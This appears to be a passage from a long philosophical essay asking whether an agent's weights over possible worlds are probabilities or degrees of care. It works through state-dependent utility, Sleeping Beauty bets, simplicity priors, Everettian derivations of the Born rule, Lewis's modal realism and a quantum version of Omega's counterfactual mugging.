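We can't tell from an agent's choices which reading it uses, because those choices depend only on the product of c and u. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to infer people's beliefs from their bets, and call it the problem of *state-dependent utility*.

The best-known example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops it into several cases. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. On Savage's approach, she could find out by having someone offer him bets on the result.

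Suppose the husband thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die, but he would enjoy money only half as much if she died. A dollar that he wins if she lives is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him now, and a dollar that he wins if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He therefore bets like someone who values money the same either way and thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die. Savage's method assigns a probability of 2/3 to her survival, although he believes it is 1/2. If nothing at all would matter to him after her death, he won't bet a cent on her dying at any odds, and the method assigns her survival a probability of 1.

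Some effects of grief on the value of money can be detected from a person's bets. Suppose that if Mr. Smith's wife dies, he will become more cautious, and each sum of money will be worth its square root to him. He can bet on her death, which has a probability of 0.5, or on her both living and a certain lottery ball coming up, which has a probability of 0.1. With a prize of $100, he prefers the bet on the ball, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With a prize of $9, he prefers the bet on her death, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. No fixed pair of beliefs can explain both choices if money has the same value in both states. If grief instead halves the value of every sum, his bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and nobody could detect the change from them.

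Baccelli reports an observation by the economist Edi Karni that shows how general this is. In the notation used here, take any positive number a(w) for each world and define

$$c'(w)=\frac{a(w)\,c(w)}{\sum_v a(v)\,c(v)},\qquad u'(w,\pi)=\frac{u(w,\pi)}{a(w)}$$

For every world, c′ × u′ is c × u divided by the same constant, so the policies keep their ranking. The new weights can be almost anything, as long as no world with positive weight drops to zero. Accordingly, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler combine utilities that depend on the event with probabilities that are not unique. They then need a separate argument from economic theory to single out one set of probabilities as the agent's own.

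Savage replied by redescribing the outcomes. Mr. Smith's "$50" becomes either "$50 and she has died" or "$50 and she has lived", and each of these can have one fixed value. Baccelli objects that the method requires Mr. Smith to rank impossible options, such as one that gives him "$50 and she has lived" even if she dies. The method also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although the aim was to handle it.

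Karni and Schmeidler separate belief from value by having Mr. Smith rank lotteries over the fuller outcomes, each with a stated probability that his wife lives. His own opinion of her chances doesn't affect this ranking, so we can use it to work out how much money would matter to him if she lives and if she dies. Dividing that out of his ordinary bets leaves his beliefs. But some of these rankings don't correspond to any choice he could make, because he can't choose her chances. For example, he might rank a lottery in which she has a 30% chance of living against one in which she has a 60% chance. Baccelli concludes that we can identify beliefs only if we count preferences that go beyond choices.

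This method would not help us decide between Dai's readings. To apply it, we would have to ask an agent how it ranks a 30% chance and a 60% chance that the heads world is the real one. An agent that takes all worlds to be equally real would not understand the question.

Watching how an agent learns doesn't settle the matter either. The earlier test of a few hundred coin tosses can identify an agent that simply cares less about heads. But an agent could instead weight each whole sequence of tosses by how much it cares about it, and those weights could match the probabilities assigned by an agent that suspects the coin is biased. If both agents drop the sequences that no longer fit as the tosses come in, they will accept and refuse the same bets throughout.

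### Sleeping Beauty's bets

David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, tries to define probabilities by bets anyway: an event's probability is given by the odds at which one would be equally happy to bet on it or against it. Matolcsi also describes anticipation as a kind of bet. To anticipate something is to spend time thinking about its consequences, and that time is wasted if the event doesn't happen.

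It is hard to choose the prizes for the bets. Someone who wants to know whether hyperinflation is more than 10% likely can't find out by asking whether they would prefer ten dollars if it happens or one dollar if it doesn't, because after hyperinflation ten dollars may buy almost nothing. Matolcsi therefore tries using experiences as prizes, such as eating a piece of chocolate.

In the well-known Sleeping Beauty puzzle, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is? *Halfers* answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

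Suppose that each time she wakes, Beauty can bet on heads, winning $2 if the coin landed heads and losing $1 if it landed tails. If she always bets, she wins $2 after heads and loses $1 twice after tails, so on average she breaks even. These odds correspond to a probability of 1/3 for heads.

With chocolate, the answer depends on what she thinks of repeated experiences. At each waking, she chooses between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece if a new random number between 0 and 1 is below *p*. If a second chocolate counts in full even though she has forgotten the first, she is indifferent when

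$$\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12\cdot 2p=\tfrac12,\quad\text{so } p=\tfrac13$$

She might instead think that having the same experience twice, with no memory of the first time, is no better than having it once. After tails, only the chance of getting at least one chocolate then matters, and she is indifferent when

$$\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12\left(1-(1-p)^2\right)=\tfrac12,\quad\text{so } p=\frac{3-\sqrt5}{2}\approx 0.382$$

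Matolcsi thinks two forgotten chocolates are better than one but not twice as good, which puts the "probability" of heads somewhere in between. The figure also depends on details that seem unrelated to the coin. For example, if the researchers drew one random number and used it at both wakings, someone who counts repeated experiences once would be indifferent at exactly 1/2.

Matolcsi next considers bets that pay out in happy planets, which appear far away and affect nothing on Earth. With these bets, Beauty's answer goes back to 1/3. But happy planets don't work for every question either. If we bet on how many alien civilisations exist, one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe that is already full of them.

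Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, finds a similar dependence on values. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total gained over all her wakings, a policy of paying £*x* is worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)+\tfrac12(-x)=1-\tfrac32x$$

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she treats her wakings as different people and cares about their average gain, the policy is worth

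$$\tfrac12(1-x)+\tfrac12(-x)=\tfrac12-x$$

and she should pay no more than 50p, like a halfer.

Even selfish agents can value the coupon differently. In another version of the case, nobody exists beforehand, and a machine creates one person after heads or two after tails. The two possible people are Beauty and Snow White, and after heads the machine is equally likely to create either. If Beauty cares only about her own body, a heads world that contains only Snow White counts for nothing to her. The coupon is then worth ½(1 − *x*) − ¼*x* to her, and she will pay up to £2/3. If she instead cares about whoever has her mind after heads, including an identical Snow White, she will pay only up to 50p.

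Beauty can average over more people than her own copies. If she includes ten other people who gain and lose nothing, her limit rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches £2/3 as she includes more, even though the coin hasn't changed. Halfers face a related problem in disputes over probability, where they must decide whom to count as an observer, and Armstrong thinks the two are closely analogous.

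He concludes that probability is the wrong concept to use in these cases. Counting how often Beauty guesses correctly doesn't help, because one can count either wakings or whole experiments. Arguments that an agent with incoherent beliefs will lose money don't help either, because they depend on how much each copy values the others. His *anthropic decision theory* uses only what all sides accept: the coin's probability of 1/2, what Beauty values, and that her copies will decide alike.

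This doesn't show that probability is always just a matter of care. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the coin lands heads half the time, but they differ over how to count people who have the same evidence. Matolcsi still uses probabilities for rain and inflation, and gives them up only for questions such as whether we live in a simulation.

### Equal weights and short programs

Equal weights for every world seem the fairest way to represent ignorance, but they work only if the number of worlds is finite. In an infinite list, equal positive weights add up to infinity and zero weights add up to zero, so the total can never be one. Measuring the share of each kind of world in longer and longer stretches of the list doesn't solve this, because the share depends on the order of the list. If we number the worlds and list them as 1, 2, 3 and so on, about half of any long stretch will be even,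 but if we list the same worlds with two odd numbers before each even one, only about a third will be.

The usual alternative gives more weight to simpler worlds. Suppose that each world can be described by a computer program that, when run, produces everything that happens there. The program runs on a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of about 2 to the power −*n*, so each extra bit halves the weight. Starting from weights like these and updating on what one observes is called *Solomonoff induction*.

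Giving more weight to worlds with shorter programs explains why we expect the sun to rise on 1 June. A world where the sun stops rising on that date fits everything anyone has seen before then, but its program needs an extra clause. If the clause takes 30 bits, that world gets about a billionth of the weight of the world without the clause.

The weight is only "about" 2 to the power −*n* because there are 2 to the power *n* strings of length *n*. If every string counted as a program, weights of exactly 2 to the power −*n* would add up to 1 for each length, and to infinity over all lengths. Matolcsi avoids this by making the weights shrink somewhat faster, for which it is enough to divide them by *n*² as well. Dai describes another version, in which the machine reads an endless tape of random bits. The chance that the tape begins with a given *n*-bit program is exactly 2 to the power −*n*.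 Every tape counts equally, and simpler worlds get more weight because more tapes produce them.

But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Matolcsi imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. On most machines, a description of the laws of physics that also places Bigfoot next door at this moment is much longer than the laws alone, but it is very short on a sufficiently contrived machine with Bigfoot built into its programming language.

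Defenders of simplicity weights reply that the choice of machine has a limited effect. If a 40-bit program lets one machine imitate another, then anything that takes *n* bits on the second takes at most *n* + 40 on the first. Under the tape version, the first machine can give a world less weight than the second does by a factor of at most about a trillion, and enough evidence will outweigh any such factor. Matolcsi answers that nobody has unlimited evidence, and he has to decide now whether to go next door and risk being eaten by Bigfoot. A world with Bigfoot behind the door and one without him look exactly the same until somebody opens it, so the evidence gathered so far can't favour either. The guarantee limits the total number of such surprises that the friend's machine can get badly wrong, but it doesn't rule out a bad prediction about this room.

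Dai treats the choice of machine as an example of the information that any prior contains. That choice needs an explanation if the prior is supposed to represent ignorance.

Simplicity weights also give some worlds no weight at all. Suppose aliens who have always proved honest and kind tell us they have a device that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. No computer can do this for every program, so no program can produce a world with such a device in it. Matolcsi, who takes the case from Dai, asks whether we should be certain the aliens are lying. If the weights represent care instead of probability, the result is just as odd, because the agent would have decided in advance that nothing in such a world could matter.

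### Caring about simple worlds

Scott Garrabrant keeps the simplicity weights but treats them as values. He thinks no world is more real than any other, but he cares more about worlds with simpler mathematical laws. He makes the same decisions as someone who thinks simple worlds are more likely, because both give each world the same weight. The choice of machine is also less of a problem for him, because he can use whatever notion of simplicity matches what he finds important, as people do with other values.

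The orderliness of the world we see is harder to explain. Someone who believes in reality fluid can answer that simple worlds have more of it. Garrabrant has no comparable answer and thinks the question is confused, because calling an orderly world unlikely already assumes weights that measure how likely each world is. He can still prepare for the sun to rise, because he cares most about the worlds in which it does. If anticipating something just means betting one's time on it, as Matolcsi proposes, then expecting a sunrise consists only of this preparation.

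Many people will feel that this leaves something out. A commenter on Dai's post recalls trying wishful thinking when younger and finding that nothing happened. This seemed to be evidence about the kind of world the commenter was in, rather than about the commenter's values. In the same discussion, Dai suggested that an algorithm that cares about worlds in proportion to their simplicity might experience this caring as a conviction that the real world is simple. That is possible but hard to test, since the algorithm would behave the same way whether or not the conviction was true.

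The proposal may also seem unfair, because it gives a person's pain less weight if the laws of their universe take longer to write down. A partial answer is that an agent could care equally about every random tape, and people in simple worlds would then get more of its concern because more tapes contain them. But the agent would need a reason to be fair to tapes instead of to people, and it would still have to choose a machine to read the tapes.

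### Caring about many kinds of world

Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, agrees with Garrabrant that the weights are a matter of value but doesn't share Garrabrant's values. Matolcsi is a mathematician by training and finds simplicity attractive, but no more than many other things. One could also rank worlds by how dramatic they are, and give 1/2 of one's concern to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on. This appeals to Matolcsi about as much as ranking them by simplicity.

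He calls his alternative *Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care*, or OSAC. The agent cares about several distributions, each of which spreads weight over worlds and over moments within them. Each distribution has a share of the agent's total concern, which caps how much the agent can gain from it. One distribution might cover every point of space and time in our universe, discounted by 1% for each billion years since the Big Bang. If its share is 2%, filling the whole universe with joy achieves 2% of everything the agent wants. Raising the joyful part of the universe from 0.2% to 0.3%, after discounting, achieves 0.002%. To choose between acts, the agent adds up each act's effects, and those of every decision logically correlated with it, across all the distributions.

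The limits stop any one hypothesis from dominating the others. If the agent learns that there are a hundred times as many stars as it thought, the distribution's share stays at 2% instead of rising to 200%. If it learns that it can't affect much of the universe, it gives up on that 2% and focuses on the other hypotheses.

Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of his concern to distributions based on mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to "mystical" distributions. One favours the most dramatic worlds, another the best worlds, and another the worst, where he would like to make things a little less bad. He thinks it would be cheating to start with simplicity alone, because simple laws appeal to us only after we have seen physics work. He imagines a voice from a burning bush telling him that this is the most just and merciful of worlds and is full of spirits and miracles. He thinks it would be strange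 to walk away because he had already decided to care only about worlds with simple laws.

One might expect someone with these weights to live very differently from other people. Matolcsi argues that he should mostly act as if the world were what it seems, because he can do little for the other distributions. If he were in one of the most dramatic worlds, he would expect to see something like dragons. What he sees is objects that all fall at the same rate. He could still affect dramatic worlds from here if, say, a god in one of them made our orderly world in order to find and recruit good people. But there is no particular reason why the god would choose an orderly world over a beautiful one. He therefore gives this sort of story the same 0.1% that he gives to simplicity, and then divides by four because such stories are unnatural. The influence of his choices through the mystical distributions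 comes to

$$99.9\%\times 0.1\%\times\tfrac14\approx 0.025\%$$

compared with 0.1% through the simple ones. So about 20% of the influence is mystical.

Two more adjustments reduce the mystical share. We seem to live at an unusually important time for a world like ours, whereas a god recruiting people might just as easily pick a medieval peasant, which lowers the share to about 10%. It is also very hard to know what would help in a world whose purpose we can't make out, which lowers it to about 1% and leaves the other 99% to simple worlds. For the sake of the remaining 1%, Matolcsi recommends becoming wiser and more virtuous, and calling one's grandparents a bit more often.

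Matolcsi admits that the numbers are more or less made up, but the 20% hardly depends on how little he cares about simplicity. He uses 0.1% both as his direct concern for simple worlds and as the chance that an orderly world is the way to reach the others, so it nearly cancels out, and using 0.001% in both places would also give 20%. The result depends on the two figures being equal. If the chance of reaching the mystical worlds from an orderly one were 1%, with his concern for simplicity still at 0.1%, the mystical share would start at about 71%, and the same later adjustments would leave about 9%. Perhaps a god would care no more about simplicity than Matolcsi does, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell.

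### Bigfoot in the next room

If the weights are only a matter of care, the friend who gives Bigfoot a 50% chance may not be mistaken. He may just care a great deal about worlds where Bigfoot is next door. Matolcsi finds this hard to accept and doesn't think we should treat such an estimate like a preference for vanilla over chocolate. A commenter on Dai's post similarly objected, asking whether a creationist and a rational atheist would then differ only in taste. The commenter added that if people can choose their weights, they might as well choose a "wishful thinking" prior, on which everything turns out as they want.

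Dai replies that people don't get to choose their caring weights, and that giving all one's weight to pleasant worlds would be like changing one's utility function so that everything had infinite value. Those weights and the evidence determine which decisions are right, and people can easily get this wrong. The friend has presumably looked into many rooms without finding Bigfoot. Suppose his weights treat all rooms alike, and he starts with equal weight on every possible frequency of Bigfoots, from none of the rooms to all of them. After 1,000 rooms without a Bigfoot, he should assign a chance of 1 in 1,002 to finding one in the next room. He can defend 50% only if he cares especially about worlds in which the first 1,000 rooms have no Bigfoot and the next one does.

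He would also have to act on it. Someone with those weights would pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if Bigfoot is there. Dai tests the commenter's wishful prior by asking what you would do if you became convinced that all possible worlds are real and had to decide how much to care about each. Would you put all your money into lottery tickets? If you would carry on much as before, Dai says, you already care more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point and promised to think about it.

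The commenter had also asked why anyone should worry about worlds that are hard to improve when there are infinitely many others in which everything goes well by default. Part of the answer is that a world where things go equally well whatever the agent does has no effect on how it ranks its policies, however much weight that world has. Giving extra weight to worlds that go well by default is therefore harmless only if precautions have no downside. If locking the door reduces value by 1 in every world but prevents a loss of 20 in worlds with a burglar, locking it is worthwhile when those worlds have more than 5% of the weight. An agent that reduced their share from 10% to 1% because it preferred not to think about burglars would leave the door unlocked.

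None of these replies works against a friend who really has the strange weights and acts on them consistently. Reading the weights as beliefs doesn't refute him either, because he can point to a machine on which his prior is simple, and he and his critics have the same evidence until somebody opens the door. Neither reading gives a justification for the starting weights that he would have to accept.

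Whether the weights are beliefs or degrees of care affects how people should respond to a disagreement. Suppose the friend raises his figure slightly, to 60%, and bets $100 at even odds with someone who gives Bigfoot almost no chance. If the weights are beliefs, at least one of the two is misjudging the facts, and each has some reason to ask what the other knows. If the weights are degrees of care, the bet is a trade in which each person gives up money in worlds they care about less to have it in worlds they care about more. Both can be fully informed and satisfied with the deal, and they have nothing to argue about. That account seems reasonable when two people have different hopes for distant universes, but poor when they are standing outside the same door.

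## Weighting quantum branches and other worlds held to exist

The man who expects Bigfoot next door can weight worlds strangely because nothing outside him determines what the weights should be. Quantum mechanics provides its own weights for different worlds, and under the many-worlds interpretation, all of those worlds exist. Under that interpretation, someone who refuses to pay Omega because the heads world isn't real would need another reason.

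That reading is the many-worlds interpretation, or *Everett interpretation*, after the physicist Hugh Everett. The theory gives each branch a number called an *amplitude*, and the square of the amplitude's size is the branch's *weight*. When a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one. Physicists ordinarily treat an outcome's weight as its probability. This is the *Born rule*, and experiments support it extremely well.

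It is hard to see what "probability" could mean if every outcome happens. Outcomes with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 will both occur, and an agent who knows the theory knows this before the measurement.

### Caring about one's successors

In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) argues that an Everettian doesn't need uncertainty. Suppose Alice is about to measure a particle's spin. One of her successors will see "up" and another "down". Simon Saunders had argued that Alice should feel uncertain about which of them she will become. Greaves replies that Alice will become each of them, so there is no further fact she doesn't know.

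Alice needs a way to weigh her successors' interests against each other. Greaves follows Derek Parfit in holding that I care about a future person as myself because of how that person's mind and body connect with mine. Both of Alice's successors have this connection to her, so she has the usual reason to care about both. Greaves proposes that she should care about them in proportion to the weights of their branches.

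In Greaves's example, if she signs a form before the measurement, her spin-up successor has to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Let chocolate be worth 1, olives −1 and nothing 0. If spin-down has weight 0.7, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she should sign. Greaves doesn't think the spin-up successor is any less real. She is willing to say there is *less* of that successor, but the proposal doesn't depend on talking this way.

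An account based on caring weights also has to explain why experiments support quantum mechanics, since a theory on which every result occurs somewhere fits any laboratory record. Greaves conjectures that an agent with these weights may treat the usual data as evidence for the theory. She argues that if the agent bets by its caring weights and then revises its confidence in the theory in some way other than updating, a bookmaker can offer it a series of bets that loses money in every branch. She admits that the argument does not work against someone who refuses to revise their confidence at all.

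### The Deutsch–Wallace theorem

An agent could care about its successors in many other proportions. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch offered a proof that a rational Everettian has to use the Born weights, and the philosopher David Wallace developed it. The version in Wallace (2009), *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, begins with two branches of equal weight. One game gives Alice's successor a prize after "up", and another after "down". If each successor erases the record of the result once the rewards are given, both games leave exactly the same physical state, with a prize in one branch of weight 0.5 and no prize in the other. Alice doesn't care about the erased records, so she should value the games equally.

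Now suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, with a prize in the heavier branch, and a further quantum event splits that branch into nine branches of weight 0.1 each without affecting anyone's reward. Alice should be indifferent to this split. There are now ten branches of equal weight, and by the earlier argument she should count them equally. Nine of them contain the prize, so the prize counts for 0.9 of its full value. Wallace extends the reasoning to weights that aren't fractions and to rewards of any kind.

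The argument depends on several axioms. *Branching indifference* is the assumption that Alice doesn't care about splitting in itself if it leaves everyone's rewards the same. *State supervenience* means that her preferences depend only on the physical states her acts produce. *Diachronic consistency* requires her to prefer one continuation to another if each of her successors would prefer it.

The result is stronger than its counterpart in ordinary decision theory. Savage's theorem shows that a rational agent bets by *some* set of probabilities, which could include near certainty that a normal-looking coin will land heads. Wallace's theorem shows that the agent must use the probabilities given by the Born rule. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) judges the proof mostly correct as mathematics, with some problems that look fixable, so the dispute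 is mainly about the axioms. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects that Equivalence, an assumption in an earlier version of the proof, is just the Born rule under another name. The 2009 version derives Equivalence from the axioms above, so the dispute becomes whether a rational agent must accept those axioms.

Greaves's doubts concern the axiom in Deutsch's version that Wallace called *Measurement Neutrality*. It requires an agent not to care how a device measures a quantity, as long as the device does measure it. One device might measure a particle directly and produce two branches, while another first links the particle to a second system and produces ten, nine of them with the first result. The difference might not matter to Alice if she were simply uncertain about which result she would see, but if she cares about all her successors, she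 might reasonably care how many of them get the prize.

Greaves therefore concedes that her own reading of the weights makes Measurement Neutrality less plausible. She still thinks the axiom is true, but she accepts it because she accepts the Born rule, not the reverse. In her view, caring about branches in proportion to their weight needs little more justification than caring about one's own future, and the theorem shows that the attitude is coherent. She also finds it encouraging that sensible rivals are hard to find.

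### Counting branches

An alternative to using Born weights is to care equally about every branch, since all are equally real. Suppose a measurement will leave two branches with Born weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice can choose to have $10 in the first or $30 in the second. Using the Born weights, the $10 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the $30 is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3. If the branches have equal weight, the $10 is worth 5 and the $30 is worth 15.

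After the measurement, stray particles may split these branches further, but everyone in the first branch keeps their $10 and everyone in the second keeps their $30.

| Further splitting | $10, Born weights | $30, Born weights | $10, equal weight per branch | $30, equal weight per branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| First branch splits into 3 | 9 | 3 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| First branch splits into 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
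| First splits into 9, second into 81 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 27 |

The Born values stay the same because the new weights always add up to the old ones. The counting agent switches its preference from the $30 to the $10 and back again because of events unrelated to the money. To choose well, it would have to predict every such event in both branches.

Counting branches can give an outcome two different weights even when the final branches are the same. In Wallace (2005), *Three kinds of branching universe*, a coin toss splits the world in two, and a second toss splits the heads branch again. An agent that counts branches at each split gives the first heads a weight of 1/2. If the same three branches had come from a single three-way split, two of them would be heads branches, and the agent would give heads 2/3. If a bet on heads pays out after the branching, the final state is the same either way, apart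 from records that nobody cares about. Wallace left this paper unpublished and warns readers not to assume he still endorses it, but the inconsistency is easy to check.

He later objects that there is no definite number of branches to count. Branches form through *decoherence*, in which a system's interactions with its surroundings stop its possible states from interfering with each other. Decoherence doesn't set exact boundaries between branches, so one can divide the same quantum state into a few broad branches or many narrow ones. Greaves makes the same point and adds that a slightly different division can greatly change the number of branches with a given result without changing their total weight.

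A different method of counting may still work. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) agrees that the old rule of weighting every branch equally doesn't apply once decoherence defines the branches, but defends another method whose ratios match the Born rule. It also requires any acceptable rule's answers to change continuously with the quantum state. Equal weighting fails this test because a branch would count in full at a quantum weight of one billionth but not at all at zero. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) goes further and, citing Wallace, says that equal weighting conflicts with the axioms of probability.

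### Not knowing which branch one is in

In *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014), Sean Carroll and Charles Sebens derive the Born rule from an observer's beliefs about which branch she is in, instead of from how much she cares about each branch. They consider the time after a measurement has split the world but before the observer has seen the result. If the observer, Alice, keeps her eyes shut, she can know the complete state of the universe and still not know which branch she is in.

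Their longer paper, *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), argues that Alice should not simply give each branch the same probability. The argument uses the *Epistemic Separability Principle*. Roughly, Alice's confidence about which observer she is should not depend on what happens elsewhere in the universe. Counting branches violates this principle. Suppose a distant particle splits the 0.9 branch into nine branches of weight 0.1 each. If Alice counts branches, she goes from 50% confident that she is in the original branch to 90% confident that she is in one of the nine, although nothing near her has changed. If she instead gives equal probability only to branches of equal weight, the nine together get 0.9, and by the principle she should have given 0.9 to the original branch before it split.

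This resembles Wallace's reasoning but explains a different attitude. Alice has to choose between the $10 and the $30 before the measurement, when she isn't uncertain about anything. Greaves had already considered having Alice adopt in advance the strategy she would choose with her eyes shut after the measurement, since she will learn nothing relevant in between. Greaves thinks this works but misidentifies why Alice favours the heavier branch. In Greaves's view, Alice cares more about her successor there, and would favour that branch even if neither successor was ever uncertain.

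The accounts also differ after Alice looks. As with Dai's readings of the weights, her belief that she is in the other branch drops to zero, but she may still care about the people there.

### Caring about the whole distribution

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects to averaging over branches, whatever their weights. Only one outcome of an ordinary bet will exist, but every outcome of a quantum bet will, so the bettor's choice produces a distribution of rewards among real people. She can have preferences about that distribution, and decision theory doesn't determine which distribution she should prefer.

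Price imagines that a shark has bitten off one of his legs. Surgeons offer to copy his other leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that he will lose both legs, and he gladly accepts. He then learns that they will copy his whole body and take a leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. This bothers him a great deal, and he is just as bothered when he learns that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

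In the ordinary case, he could ignore the legless man because he was confident that no such man would exist, but in the quantum case he knows that the man will exist and suffer. Price thinks a caring weight would have to affect Alice's choices in the same way as confidence that someone doesn't exist, while being compatible with certainty that they do. He doesn't see what could justify this.

He compares quantum bets to dividing goods among a group. Taking a weighted average always allows small gains for many people to make up for a large loss to one. It also favours leaving six of one's children $1,100 each and the seventh $1,000 over leaving all seven $1,000 each, though many parents would prefer the equal division.

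Greaves replies that the people in a quantum bet are all *me*, as in an ordinary gamble, whereas dividing goods among children affects several different people. Price answers that the only "me" decision theory needs is the one making the choice. People bet for their children's benefit, and can do so even on their deathbeds. Greaves also has trouble explaining why the trade-offs are fair. Suffering at the dentist for my later comfort seems acceptable because I will be there to enjoy it, but Alice's legless successor will never receive anything from the successor who can walk.

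Wallace has a more formal reply, based on diachronic consistency. Suppose Alice scores a distribution by taking the average and subtracting the gap between the branches' payoffs. She will have two successors, on branches of equal weight. One will get $2, and the other can choose between $2 and $3. Before the split, Alice scores the equal result at 2 and the unequal one at 2.50 − 1 = 1.50, so she wants the second successor to take $2. But that successor, looking only at their own future, takes $3. Wallace allows that a person can sometimes be in conflict with their later self, but he argues that branching is so constant that a general conflict of this kind would make it impossible to act on any plan.

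Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, doubts this, because nobody makes decisions as often as the world branches. Finkelstein also points out that Born weighting itself gives Alice a concern that her successors lack, since she cares about the weights of their branches and neither successor knows or cares about the weight of their own branch. This is a fair reply to the claim that having unshared concerns is irrational, but the two cases still differ, because Born weighting never leads Alice to overrule a choice that affects only the successor who makes it.

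If the successor keeps caring about the other branch, the conflict disappears, because they score the results as Alice did and take $2. Machina's mother, who refuses to toss the coin a second time, is similarly consistent because she remembers that the losing child had a chance. Wallace considered a related example from Adam Elga, in which someone would rather be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others than a physicist in all of them. In his 2005 paper, Wallace partly answers such cases as Broome would, by describing each outcome more fully. An agent that dislikes inequality between branches can do the same, but its descriptions must then mention branches it is not in.

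Finkelstein describes a stranger agent, the Stoic, who satisfies all of Wallace's axioms and still ignores the weights. After any game, in some branch of minuscule weight, a quantum fluke has put all the money in the world in the Stoic's pocket. The Stoic always expects to be in that branch, so he ranks all games equally. Wallace's theorem technically holds, because the Stoic acts as if every reward had the same utility. Nobody should imitate the Stoic, but it is hard to say why without assuming that tiny weights don't matter much, which is part of what the Born rule was supposed to establish.

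The theorem therefore gives someone who wants to average over branches good reason to use the Born weights instead of counting branches, but much less reason to average at all.

### If every possible world exists

The philosopher David Lewis held that far more exists than quantum branches. According to his *modal realism*, every way a world could be is a way that some world is. These worlds are as concrete as ours and have no causal contact with each other. "Actual" works like "here", so the people in each world correctly call their own world actual. *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* (Bricker 2014) explains that Lewis believed in these worlds because the hypothesis is so useful in philosophy, somewhat as mathematicians accept sets because sets are useful in mathematics.

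On Lewis's view, the actual world differs from other possible worlds only in being ours. Robert Adams argued in *Theories of Actuality* (1974) that this leaves us no good reason to care which possibilities are actual, since if I prevent some evil here, the same evil still happens in another world, to someone just as real.

In *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003), Mark Heller illustrates the charge with the case of a drowning child. I can wade into a pond and save the child, or keep my clothes dry. If modal realism is true, both possibilities are worlds that exist. Whichever I choose, someone just like me in another world does the opposite when faced with an identical child. One child lives and one drowns either way, so my choice seems to make no difference to how many children drown.

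Changing the caring weights doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a child is saved in one world, which has weight c₁, and drowns in another, which has weight c₂. If a saved child is worth 1 and a drowned one 0, the total is c₁ × 1 + c₂ × 0 = c₁, whichever world turns out to be mine. The weighting rule can guide an agent only if the worlds being weighted leave open what the agent does, but Lewis's worlds already include everything that everyone does.

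Lewis replied in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that we don't, and shouldn't, want only that good things happen somewhere. *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism* (sordavie, 2004) quotes his remark that wanting to live is an "egocentric" want. Someone who wants to live isn't satisfied if a counterpart lives instead. We also care about our friends and the strangers who share our world, and we don't want to do harm ourselves. Only someone who cares solely about the total good across all worlds has a reason to be indifferent.

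This works well for friends and for one's own life. It fits the pond case less well, because the child may be a stranger and it seems wrong to say that the reason to help is that the child is *ours*. Still, Lewis can say that I owe help to the child in front of me because I am the one who can give it, and I can't wade into my counterpart's pond. A doctor likewise has reason to treat her patient even if she knows that a doctor elsewhere will neglect one.

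Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, argues that whether a person has an obligation in a given world doesn't depend on what worlds are, and that people who think other worlds are abstract can answer Adams no better than Lewis can. But Heller's argument is troubling because of the second drowning child, and if other worlds are abstract, there is no such child.

An Everettian is better protected from Adams's objection than Lewis is, because choices can change the weights. Greaves points out that when an agent chooses between quantum games, only the chosen game takes place, though all *its* outcomes do. If Alice decides to save the child, the rescue might happen in branches with a total weight of 0.99, and if she decides against it, only 0.01. Price worries that even here some of her successors will fail to do what she decided, so it isn't clear what an effective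 choice would be. The reply has to be that a weight of 0.99 for the rescue is much better than 0.01. Someone who gives no importance to weights can't give this reply, so they are almost as exposed to the objection as Lewis.

### Omega with a quantum coin

Suppose Omega decides whether to ask for $100 by measuring a quantum system whose two outcomes have equal weight. Alice sees tails, while someone with her past in the heads branch has either $10,000 or nothing.

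As before, an agent that counts only what its act causes will refuse to pay. If Alice instead treats her choice as determining Omega's prediction, which none of the bets above required, then whether she pays depends on whom she cares about.

| What counts after tails | Quantum coin | Nesov's coin |
|---|---|---|
| All worlds, by their prior weights | Pays | Pays |
| Everyone who exists, by branch weight | Pays | Refuses |
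| Only one's own branch and its future | Refuses | Refuses |

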